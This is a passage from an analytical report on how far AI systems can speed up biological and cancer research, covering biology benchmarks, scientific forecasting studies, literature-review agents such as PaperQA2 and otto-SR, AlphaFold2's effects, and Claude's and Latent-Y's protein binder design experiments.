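In April 2026 the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30 percent of the 23 difficult questions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that its models can sometimes outperform a panel of experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Anthropic selected questions that the panel had failed to solve. A new panel of five would probably solve a few of them too.

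Anthropic ran each model five times on every question, which shows how far a user can rely on a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4 percent of the questions that experts could solve and 23.5 percent of the others. Its consistency fell as well:

| Of the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once | Solved by an expert | Solved by no expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in 4 or 5 attempts | 86 percent | 44 percent |
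| Correct in only 1 or 2 attempts | 9 percent | 44 percent |

Claude Mythos Preview wrote this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with it. The right-hand column probably represents only nine questions, four in each row and one in between, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a scientist with an open question has no answer key, and if a model gives five different answers, the scientist can't tell which one is right. That may not matter much when a quick experiment can test all five, but an answer that appears once in five attempts is of little use when each test takes months.

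Newer models do much better. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic gives these results:

| Model | Questions an expert solved | Questions no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.4 percent | 51.8 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3 percent | 44.1 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1 percent | 28.8 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6 percent | 32.9 percent |

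The best score on the difficult questions therefore rose from 30 to 52 percent in about five months. The system card doesn't repeat the consistency analysis, so some of the gain could still come from questions that the models answer correctly only occasionally.

A company that tests its own models on its own benchmark needs an outside check. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent ranking from 5 November, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.1 percent over all questions, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.3 percent, slightly less than Anthropic's figures imply. Judging by its counts, Vals AI probably used about 90 questions, so each is worth 1.1 points and fewer than two questions separate the top five models. GPT-6.1 Sol took about nine minutes per question and cost about 37 cents.

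Other benchmarks support this picture, though scores vary by skill. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81 percent of the 100 similar tasks in CompBioBench, a benchmark from the drug companies Genentech and Roche. In Anthropic's September tests, the best model scored 62 percent at analysing gene activity in single cells and 70 percent at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols. When models ranked mutant proteins by how well they would work, the best ranking had a correlation of only 0.49 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences beat the ordinary one on tests that included medicinal chemistry and laboratory protocols, so specialised training may close part of the remaining gap.

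### Recognising a discovery and forecasting one

All these benchmarks test for answers that somebody already has, but choosing which experiments to fund requires judging what will work in future. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 1,234 were in biology and 746 in medicine, mostly from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

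The models were good at recognising how an advance might come about. When GPT-5.4 was asked which of four methods scientists had used on a problem, it chose correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it had to propose a method without options, it scored 5 out of 10. Its proposals were often workable but different from what the scientists did, so a laboratory might still find them useful even though they were wrong as forecasts.

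No model was right more than 53 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57 percent. One question was about a new kind of opioid that, in mice, strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. This finding appeared in December 2025. GPT-5.4 had rated it unlikely that researchers would show this by that month, and when asked for a date it predicted November 2029.

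The models usually predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the much older GPT-4o. Much of this error could come from how Wu and colleagues chose the events, so it does not necessarily show that science moves faster than AI systems predict. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. If a forecaster in 2024 had given sensible dates for a hundred possible discoveries, those dates would be too late for the discoveries that came early, and only those could enter the set.

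On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance even on advances from before the end of its training data, which it could in principle have remembered. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in the questions, many of which ask a model to tell a real finding from a slightly altered version of it. The answer key is again the published literature, so a model that predicts an effect won't appear because it isn't real loses the point if a journal publishes it anyway.

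In a small comparison, people got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5 percent with the same background material. However, the 100 advances all came from AI research, and GPT-4o is now very old. Wu and colleagues told participants to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a current model can forecast biology as well as a biologist.

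Training may help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results were at least as good as leading general models at predicting which of two research ideas would do better. The ideas came from language processing, where researchers can settle this by running a program. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it built on, using a benchmark of 17,000 examples from eight fields. The trained model's insights scored higher than the untrained version's in 68 percent of comparisons, as judged by a second model that estimates how often an idea will be cited. But false findings can attract hundreds of citations, so this is weak evidence that the insights are true.

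### Using a score in a forecast

A score of 80 or 90 percent on BioMysteryBench is good evidence that AI agents can take over much of the routine analysis of sequencing data, at least where the data contain a definite answer. Forecasters can reasonably expect this analysis to become much faster. The score is no direct evidence about the decisions before and after it, such as which gene to study, whether the cells are correctly labeled, or whether an effect in cells will matter to a patient.

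Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 solved 90 percent of the questions that experts could solve. But in the same document, when judging whether the model could replace leading specialists in developing biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic lists weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A drug project also needs the research skills that the model is weak in.

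Vals AI found that when models fail, they overwhelmingly give a confident wrong answer instead of indicating uncertainty. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will give about 20 wrong answers to 100 new questions, and most of them will look as confident as the correct ones. If a project relies on five of the model's answers and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

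Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to skill. Developers block some biology questions to prevent misuse, and Vals AI counts a blocked question as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safety filters refused some test questions and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit one model with the other's answers. Forecasters should therefore find out how the testers treated refusals before comparing two scores. A vetted laboratory may have access to a less restricted version, whose performance the public score could underestimate.

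## What AI's success at literature review does and does not show

Literature review was one of the first research tasks on which an AI agent outscored biologists. In September 2024 FutureHouse released PaperQA2, an agent that searches scientific papers and answers questions about them with citations. Rodriques, FutureHouse's co-founder, announced it as the "first AI agent that conducts entire scientific literature reviews on its own" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and scientific literature reviews*, 2024). Newer systems have since overtaken PaperQA2, but its developers tested it in unusual detail, and the tests show which parts of literature review it did well.

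### How PaperQA2 reads

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe four tools that the agent can use:

1. **Search.** The agent turns the question into keywords, and a search service returns about a dozen papers. The software splits the papers it can obtain into passages.
2. **Gather evidence.** The software picks the 30 passages closest in meaning to the question. A language model reads each one separately, summarises whatever helps to answer the question and scores its relevance out of 10.
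3. **Follow citations.** Starting from papers with a score of at least 8, the agent collects the papers they cite and the later papers that cite them. It keeps those linked to at least a third of its starting papers.
4. **Write.** A language model receives the 5 to 15 best summaries and writes an answer that cites them, or replies that it cannot answer.

The agent chooses the order of its steps and can search again with different keywords. It used an average of 14.5 papers per test question, and each query cost 1 to 3 dollars. Accuracy fell when the developers fixed the order of steps or gave the final model raw passages instead of summaries. Summaries by weaker models gave lower accuracy than no summaries, so better models should have improved such systems since.

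### How it compared with biologists

The main test, LitQA2, consists of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure details in recent papers. The answer had to be in the body of a paper, not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. People who had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one, answered the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools except AI, and earned more for correct answers. The approximate results per 100 questions were:

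| | PaperQA2 | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Not answered | 22 | 8 |

The word "superhuman" in the title refers to precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which was 85 percent for PaperQA2 and 74 percent for the biologists. PaperQA2 gave about half as many wrong answers as the biologists because it declined to answer more often, but it did not get more questions right.

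The developers also used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles about 240 human genes, at about eight minutes and $4.48 each. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and Wikipedia's own, without knowing which were which. Cited sources supported 86 percent of the cited statements in the AI articles and 71 percent of those in Wikipedia. Specialists writing a review might have done better than Wikipedia's volunteers. The experts checked each statement only against its source, so an accurate summary of a false finding counted as correct.

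In a third test, PaperQA2 extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 random biology papers and searched for published evidence against them. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who read its reasoning on 100 of these claims agreed with 70 percent, which implies 1.64 contradictions per paper. To check whether the reasoning had swayed the experts, Skarlinski and colleagues gave experts the same passages without the reasoning. These experts agreed with the system on only 60 percent of claims, not much better than a coin toss, and with each other on about 76 percent.

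One of the contradictions concerned LEF1, a protein found in some bowel tumours. A 2010 study linked higher levels of it to longer survival, but a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival. A company considering LEF1 as a target would want to know this, but finding the disagreement does not settle it. Other contradictions were old claims that later research had updated.

### Newer agents and whole reviews

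OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches 45 million open-access papers. It writes a draft, criticises it, searches for whatever is missing and checks the citations. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked 16 scientists to compare its answers with answers that had each taken an expert about an hour to write. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51 percent of the time when it used a small model and 70 percent when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o without OpenScholar only about 32 percent of the time, and it invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations, so most of the improvement came from the search and checking. The scientists particularly valued OpenScholar's coverage and organisation, so their preferences are not a direct measure of accuracy.

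PaperQA2 could read only text. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also reads figures and tables and draws on more than 150 million papers and patents. In one example, PaperQA3 found from a figure in the original AlphaFold2 paper that removing one elaborate component alone had only a modest effect. The paper's text did not mention this, and many researchers had believed the component was crucial. PaperQA3 also checks whether a paper has been retracted or comes from a predatory journal, to counter what its developers call a "sycophantic tendency to believe all sources".

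*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from around the end of 2025. With web search, the models were good at finding answers in the main text of papers, but much weaker with supplementary files and specialised databases, where biologists keep much of their data.

Other developers have automated systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a question, select those that meet set criteria, extract the results and often pool them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* cites an estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system called otto-SR against graduate-level researchers. Of the studies that belonged in a review, otto-SR kept 96.7 percent and the researchers kept 81.7 percent, while both rejected about 98 percent of the others.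 Otto-SR extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent for the researchers.

The developers then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may have been published after those reviews. The new data made the pooled result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports, in an abstract on the website of ISPOR, a health economics society, that the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The two days probably do not include the time of the two people who checked the output before the results were pooled.

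There is much less evidence about time saved in ordinary use. Harasgama and colleagues found 222 studies of AI tools for such reviews, of which only nine reported time or workload and only one was a randomised trial. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, an index of research on these tools, writing prompts and checking the output can cancel out the savings. Cochrane is running a more realistic test, set out in the protocol *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, which compares several AI tools with human-only work inside real reviews. The organisers can add or drop tools as results come in.

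### Why the task suited AI

AI agents became good at this task early because the answers are in documents, where a reader can check them. For each LitQA2 question, the developers knew which paper contained the answer, so they could see whether a failure came from searching or reading, and fix that step. They tuned PaperQA2 mostly on the first 147 questions, then wrote 101 new ones and found that it did about as well on them.

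When a model answers questions about the literature, having the papers matters more than general knowledge of biology. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), every model tested scored below human experts on every biology task except literature questions, where access to the papers raised scores greatly.

Most questions in drug development aren't like this, because no document contains the answer until somebody runs the experiment or trial.

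### Accurate reports and true findings

A claim that an AI system is "accurate" about the literature can mean three things, and each takes a different kind of work to check:

| What the system gets right | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What one paper reports | Blocking the enzyme slowed growth in two cell lines | Read the paper, which takes minutes |
| What the papers jointly report | Five of the seven published experiments found slower growth | Repeat the search and selection, which can take months |
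| What is true | Blocking the enzyme slows lung tumours | Repeat the experiments, which took 6 to 12 months per project at Bayer |

The evidence of AI's success is strongest for reporting what is in a single paper. PaperQA2 and otto-SR both did at least as well as trained people at finding particular facts and numbers. Those tests are weaker evidence that AI words a paper's conclusions accurately, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that general chatbots often broaden them.

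The evidence is weaker that AI can work out what many papers show together. otto-SR did well on medical reviews with set criteria for which studies to include. But laboratory papers on the same enzyme may use different cells, doses and measurements, so a system has to decide which results are comparable.

Literature agents can also give a slanted picture of the field. PaperQA2 skips papers whose full text it can't obtain. OpenScholar takes the ten most cited papers for each set of keywords from one of its search services, and gives citations some weight when it ranks passages. But some of the papers that Amgen could not reproduce were heavily cited. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports that, in a two-year programme, AI extracted data with 98 to 100 percent accuracy but captured only 85 to 98 percent of what it should have. It missed more in studies with non-significant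 findings, which are already scarce in print.

There is almost no evidence that these systems can tell whether a published finding is true. Checking for retractions identifies only a small minority of bad papers. *LABBench2* includes 150 questions that come closer to testing whether a system can judge a finding, by having it explain why experts excluded a study from a systematic review. A good answer requires judging the study's methods and relevance, but not whether its result is true.

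A rough calculation shows how much the reliability of published findings matters. Suppose a system reports striking cancer findings faithfully 86 percent of the time, as PaperQA2's gene articles did with their sources, and 40 percent of such findings hold up. About 34 percent of its statements will then be both faithful and true (0.86 × 0.4). Perfect reading would raise this to 40 percent. With the original reading accuracy, it would rise to 52 percent if 60 percent of the findings held up.

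### How much time better reading saves

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that PaperQA2 wrote its gene articles 75 to 300 times as fast as people, based on Wikipedia editors' reports of spending 10 to 40 hours on an article. But the eight senior researchers they surveyed ranked gathering existing knowledge among the least time-consuming parts of their projects. If it takes 5 percent of a five-year project, doing it 100 times as fast saves almost three months, and doing it 300 times as fast saves less than a day more. Faster systematic reviews may matter more to doctors, who could learn sooner that the evidence for a treatment has changed.

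People who expect more from literature agents can reply that laboratories also choose which experiments to run based on what they read. Edison Scientific, the company behind PaperQA3, offers an agent called Precedent that checks whether anyone has already tried an idea. Suppose each attempt to confirm a published finding takes nine months and 40 percent succeed. A company then needs an average of 22.5 months of project time per confirmed finding. If better reading raised the success rate to 50 percent, the average would fall to 18 months. The four and a half months saved per finding would be more than the reading itself took in the five-year project.

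This argument is sound if agents improve the choice, but missing negative results limit how much they can improve it. Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 42 claims that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported on, and in 98 percent of cases it correctly replied that there was no evidence. A laboratory that gets this reply still can't tell whether its idea is new or whether others tried it, failed and published nothing.

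An experiment could measure the benefit of a literature agent by having two similar groups of scientists choose findings to pursue from the same long list, one group with the agent and the other without. Laboratories would then repeat the chosen experiments without knowing which group had picked them, and count the confirmed findings per month of work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of findings confirmed from 40 to 50 percent, the laboratories would need to repeat about 385 experiments per group. Detecting a rise to 60 percent would take about 95 per group, which is still more than the 50 experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology completed in total.

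A cheaper test would have an agent and a panel of biologists each rank findings that a replication project is about to repeat anyway, by how likely they are to replicate. If the top half of the agent's ranking replicated much more often than the bottom half, and the agent predicted the results better than the biologists did, forecasters would have good reason to assume that choosing better experiments will save time.

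## What AI's success at protein structure and design does and does not show

Literature agents find answers that are already published, but AI systems that work on proteins have predicted shapes nobody had measured and designed new molecules. This is some of the best evidence that AI can speed up biology. How far that evidence applies to cancer depends on why these systems succeeded.

### Why AlphaFold worked

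A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Measuring the shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

For decades, attempts to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence made slow progress. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) explains that even with a short list of candidates, scientists had no rule accurate enough to pick the right one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 overcame both obstacles by learning from examples.

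The examples came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, which has collected measured structures since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there before publishing them. The archive now holds about 130,000 different structures, all in a standard format. The task was also well defined, because a system receives a sequence and has to return a position for each amino acid.

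AlphaFold2 also uses patterns left by evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative one. If a mutation changes the first, the protein may work only if the second changes too. Positions that change together across thousands of species' versions of the same protein are therefore likely to be close to each other. With these patterns, AlphaFold2 does nearly as well when it has no similar measured structure to copy.

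Finally, the field had a trustworthy test in the CASP competition, which has compared predictions with unreleased measurements every two years since 1994. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of amino acids that a team places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. If those percentages are 70, 86, 96 and 100, the score is 88. The organisers had long considered a prediction that scored 90 to be as accurate as an experiment.

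Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. CASP's founder, John Moult, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

This qualification matters for medicine because AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, but many proteins move as they work or change shape when a drug attaches. Mohnen and Gans point out that predicting these changes was never as clearly defined a computational problem as predicting the default shape. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position.

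### What followed for drug development

DeepMind released its first large set of predictions for free in July 2021. Hill and Stein used the release as a natural experiment. Only about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had a measured structure then. The predictions added little for those proteins but were new information for the other 92 percent. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed between 2017 and 2024. For example, if papers on the first group had grown by 10 percent and papers on the second by 32 percent, the relative increase would be 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 20 percent.

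The actual relative increase was 16 to 25 percent, depending on the method of counting papers about several proteins, and it reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. In one project, a predicted structure led biologists to suspect that three sperm proteins together recognise a protein on zebrafish eggs, and experiments supported the idea.

Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research. They counted the tests in ChEMBL, a public database that records whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. Tests on proteins with newly predicted structures did not increase significantly. The estimate is very uncertain, so AlphaFold2 may still have affected drug discovery. Only about 1 percent of the proteins had any recorded tests, drug companies keep many of their test results private, and three years may be too short for an effect to appear.

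One possible explanation is that biologists had already measured the structures of the proteins that matter most for disease. Hill and Stein doubt this because, by one estimate, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. They think it more likely that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it wants evidence from experiments in cells and animals that the protein contributes to a disease. The recent growth in basic research may therefore lead to more drug projects later.

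The evidence from patents is slightly more favourable. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared research that builds on AlphaFold2 with ordinary structural biology. Patents were 22.6 to 34.2 percent more likely to cite the AlphaFold2 research and the researchers behind it, but other leading advances in the field had a similar advantage. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold2, although researchers who took up the tool saw no such increase across their own work. Google DeepMind supported the study, and the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report. Citations are also only indirect evidence of new treatments, since a patent can cite a paper without leading to a drug.

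AlphaFold2 hasn't replaced laboratory measurement either. Hill and Stein found that researchers have deposited new structures at about the same rate as before, and many use a prediction as the starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts poorly. They estimate that deposits rose by 41 percent for a protein that it predicts confidently along its whole length. The growth came from additional structures of proteins that already had one, often showing them in a new shape or attached to another molecule. Such structures are useful to drug designers, but deposits for proteins with no earlier structure did not increase.

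That last result is hard to reconcile with Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's finding that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 produce more unusual structures. But the study compared adopters of the tool with non-adopters, and the adopters may have been moving towards unfamiliar proteins before they started using it.

### Claude's binder experiment

Designing a protein is the reverse of predicting a structure. The designer starts with a job, such as attaching to a tumour protein, and looks for a sequence that will do it. A molecule that attaches to a chosen target protein is called a binder, and many cancer drugs are antibodies that work this way. In early design campaigns, researchers had to test 10,000 to 100,000 proteins to find binders. With recent software, testing tens or hundreds is often enough, but a campaign still takes an expert days or weeks.

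Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's part. Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, the names of 16 target proteins, a budget for computing and 24 to 48 hours. For each target the agent then worked through these steps:

1. It read about the target and chose which part of its surface to attach to.
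2. It installed public design programs and used them to generate small proteins that might fit there.
3. It had other programs predict the structure of each design together with the target, and scored how confident those predictions were.
4. It altered the most promising designs and scored them again.
5. It delivered a ranked list of 30 designs.

People approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions but made no design decisions. Two independent companies then made the proteins and measured whether they bound. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements, so Anthropic excluded the 120 designs for it. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Of the designs Claude had ranked first, 49 percent bound.

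Six of the targets had also featured in open competitions, with tests in one of the same laboratories:

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2, a receptor on immune cells | 72 of 90 (80 percent) | 36 of 94 (38 percent) |
| RBX1, which helps cells destroy unwanted proteins | 28 of 90 (31 percent) | 9 of 245 (4 percent) |
| GDF-8, which limits muscle growth (inactive form) | 14 of 60 (23 percent) | 6 of 100 (6 percent) |
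| Nipah virus surface protein | 19 of 90 (21 percent) | 69 of 666 (10 percent) |
| EGFR, a growth receptor overactive in many lung tumours | 10 of 90 (11 percent) | 20 of 284 (7 percent) |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 1 of 30 (3 percent) | 1 of 106 (1 percent) |

The differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH could easily be due to chance. Adaptyv, the testing company that ran the competitions, still writes that Claude beat the hit rate in every competition. It also writes that Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times as high, but that ratio is based on only one binder from Claude and one from the competition.

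RBX1 is the best comparison, because Anthropic had the winning competition design remade and tested alongside Claude's. The laboratory measured each design's dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. The constant was 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's top-ranked design and 45 nanomolar for the competition winner. For simple binding, the occupied share is concentration ÷ (concentration + constant), so at 10 nanomolar Claude's design would occupy about 72 percent of the sites and the winner about 18 percent.

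Claude had some advantages over the competitors. Its reading list had reports or results from four of the six competitions, including the one on RBX1, so it could learn from what others had tried. It also had a computing budget of $10,000 per target when it worked on targets separately, or $50,000 in total when it worked on 14 together.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 percent as a typical hit rate today. That figure comes from a public database with a different mix of targets, and hit rates vary enormously by target. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it, and only 3 of 90 bound to an artificial protein with no evolutionary history.

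### How much of the expertise was Claude's

Claude worked from a protocol of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third was scientific guidance on which tools to use, how to score designs and what to avoid. The rest explained how to manage time, money and subordinate agents, and Anthropic had revised those parts over several trial campaigns. The protocol also required Claude to use seven specific design methods. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can carry out an expert procedure and adapt it to new targets, but weaker evidence that it could have worked out the procedure itself.

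Anthropic did not have human experts run the same campaigns with the same tools and budget, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that Claude's designs are better than theirs would be. A script that ran the tools in a fixed order would also have been a useful comparison. Claude's ranking of its designs was no better at picking out binders than the computer score it was mostly based on. Claude's contribution may have been mainly to get a dozen awkward programs working together for two days, which is valuable to any laboratory without a specialist.

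The scores also did little to predict failure. Designs for the bacterial protein that nothing bound had a median score close to 0.7, compared with 0.72 for two targets where Claude did well, so the difference showed up only in wet-lab tests.

### What binding leaves open

Nobody has measured the structure of any of these designs attached to its target, so how they fit is a prediction. Nobody has tested what they do in cells either, and a protein can attach to EGFR without blocking the signal that makes a tumour grow. Small proteins also rarely enter cells on their own, so a binder for an enzyme inside a tumour cell would need some way to reach it.

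Some designs could be difficult to test in animals. PD-L1 is a protein that many tumours use to hold off immune cells, and several cancer drugs block it. The laboratory also tested 36 of its PD-L1 binders on the mouse version of the protein, and only 2 attached, both weakly. A company could not learn much about the other 34 from tests in ordinary mice.

Adaptyv says a candidate that binds must also be stable and possible to manufacture, then work in living cells, then in more realistic tissue models, and finally in animals and people. Anthropic calls binding "just the first step" and notes that small designed proteins are not a standard type of drug.

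### A second design agent

*Latent-Y* (2026), from the company Latent Labs, describes another agent, which designs fragments of antibodies, an established type of drug. The agent plans its own design campaigns and generates the molecules with the company's own model. It found binders for 6 of 9 targets, and for each of those 6, between 1 and 28 percent of the designs bound.

The two experiments used different kinds of molecule and mostly different targets, so Claude's higher overall rate doesn't show that it is the better designer. They shared one target, TNF-alpha, a protein that drives inflammation. Latent-Y found no binder for it, and only 12 of Claude's 150 designs bound. This suggests the remaining failures depend more on the target than on the agent.

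Most of Latent-Y's campaigns ran without human help, but in one an expert caught an important mistake. The agent had chosen spots that a binder could reach only because part of the protein had been trimmed from its model of the target. After the expert pointed this out, the agent changed its approach, and 3 of its 40 designs attached to both the human and monkey versions of the target.

Latent Labs says that its agent speeds up expert design campaigns 56-fold, cutting them from two weeks to five hours. The two weeks is the average estimate of ten protein designers, not a measured time. The 56-fold figure also seems to include nights and weekends. Counting only working hours, about 80 in two weeks, would make the speedup 16-fold. The laboratory still has to make and test the proteins. If that takes two weeks, a full round shrinks from four weeks to slightly more than two.

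### Applying the conditions to cancer

AlphaFold2 and the design agents had three advantages in common. They had plenty of clean data, a precise goal and a cheap test that could prove them wrong. For AlphaFold2, the test was cheap because other laboratories had already paid for the measurements. Problems in cancer research meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Problem | Clean data | Precise goal | Cheap test |
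|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a binder for EGFR | Yes, from the Protein Data Bank and published tests of designs | Yes, tight attachment to one protein | Yes, within weeks |
| Choosing a target for a new drug | Partly, because many published findings don't replicate | Partly, because results in cells, mice and patients can differ | Only in cells, since the decisive test is a clinical trial |
| Predicting who will respond to a drug | Little, with few patients and incomplete records | Partly, because a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer | Rarely, because patients need months or years of follow-up |

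A laboratory that needs a binder can order 30 designs and keep the ones that work, so a hit rate of 27 percent is excellent and even 5 percent would often be enough. But a company that chooses the wrong drug target may not find out until Phase 2, after years of work, so it can't make up for poor choices by testing hundreds of targets in patients.

Better design therefore helps less than one would expect from the hit rates. If blocking 1 in 10 of a company's chosen targets would slow the disease, and the company gets a usable binder for 14 of every 15 targets, about 9 percent of its projects will have both a good target and a binder. Perfect design would raise this to 10 percent, whereas doubling the share of good targets would raise it to almost 19 percent.

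Predicting who will respond to a treatment is harder still. Transformer points out that there is "no Cancer Data Bank". A biopsy captures some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Each patient receives only one course of treatment at a time, and nobody sees how that person would have done on another.

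With so few patients, chance patterns are a serious problem. If researchers measure 20,000 genes in 300 patients and use the usual 5 percent threshold, about 1,000 genes will appear to predict the response even if none does. A more capable AI system could choose better among these patterns, but it would still need new patients to check its choice.

A patient's response to a drug is easier to predict when it depends largely on one measurable fault. For example, doctors already test lung tumours for mutations in EGFR, because drugs that block this receptor often shrink tumours with certain mutations and seldom help other patients. AI may find more such cases, but most cancers don't depend on a single fault.

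### Two readings of the record

Optimists expect AI to solve other problems as it did protein folding, once the data exist. *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying in an April 2025 interview that curing all disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

The history of CASP supports the optimists in one respect. Extrapolating from its results in 2016 would have suggested decades more of slow progress, but AlphaFold2 arrived four years later, so slow progress in choosing targets today is weak evidence that it will stay slow. AI's success has also spread from predicting structures to designing binders, partly because designers can use structure predictors to filter their designs. Developers are now trying to repeat that success with models of whole cells, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls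 a new frontier.

Sceptics reply that protein folding was an unusually easy case. Transformer calls it one of biology's "most tractable problems" and argues that AI does best with single molecules, which are furthest from what happens in a patient. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, makes a similar point about AlphaFold2's modest effect on patents and clinical research. It may be too early to see a larger effect, but the tool also covers only a narrow part of the work that leads to a drug.

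The two sides largely agree that data are the key, so the main question is how quickly laboratories and hospitals could collect them. Money is probably not the main obstacle. At $100,000 each, 130,000 protein structures would cost about $13 billion, less than a fifth of the $70 billion that, by Transformer's figures, went into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Companies could pay for a similar collection of experiments on cells, but five-year survival data would take at least five years to collect on any budget.

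The data may also not expand to unfamiliar proteins without deliberate effort. Mohnen and Gans found that after AlphaFold2, laboratories produced fewer structures from new protein families or with unfamiliar shapes. Future systems will train on those results, so they may improve most where biologists already know a lot. Funders could counter this by paying for measurements of neglected proteins.

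The sceptics have the stronger case on predicting drug response, and the optimists on designing molecules. A forecaster can reasonably assume that finding a first binder will soon routinely take weeks for most well-studied targets, but should not assume that choosing targets will become as quick and routine. Two developments would justify more optimism. One is a clear rise in the testing of drugs against proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 was the first to supply. The other is AI systems doing much better than the tests doctors already use in a contest like CASP, where they predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug before the trial releases its results.

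## Judging AI agents that propose and run experiments

Claude's binder experiment produced 1,320 designs with a clear result for each, so anyone can calculate a hit rate. Agents that propose and run experiments are harder to judge because their developers usually publish only a few chosen discoveries, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several such systems, but calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal".

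### Five questions to ask of a discovery

1. Who chose the problem? Picking a question that is both important and answerable is a large part of a scientist's skill. If people supplied the disease, the data and the kind of answer they wanted, the agent did only the rest.
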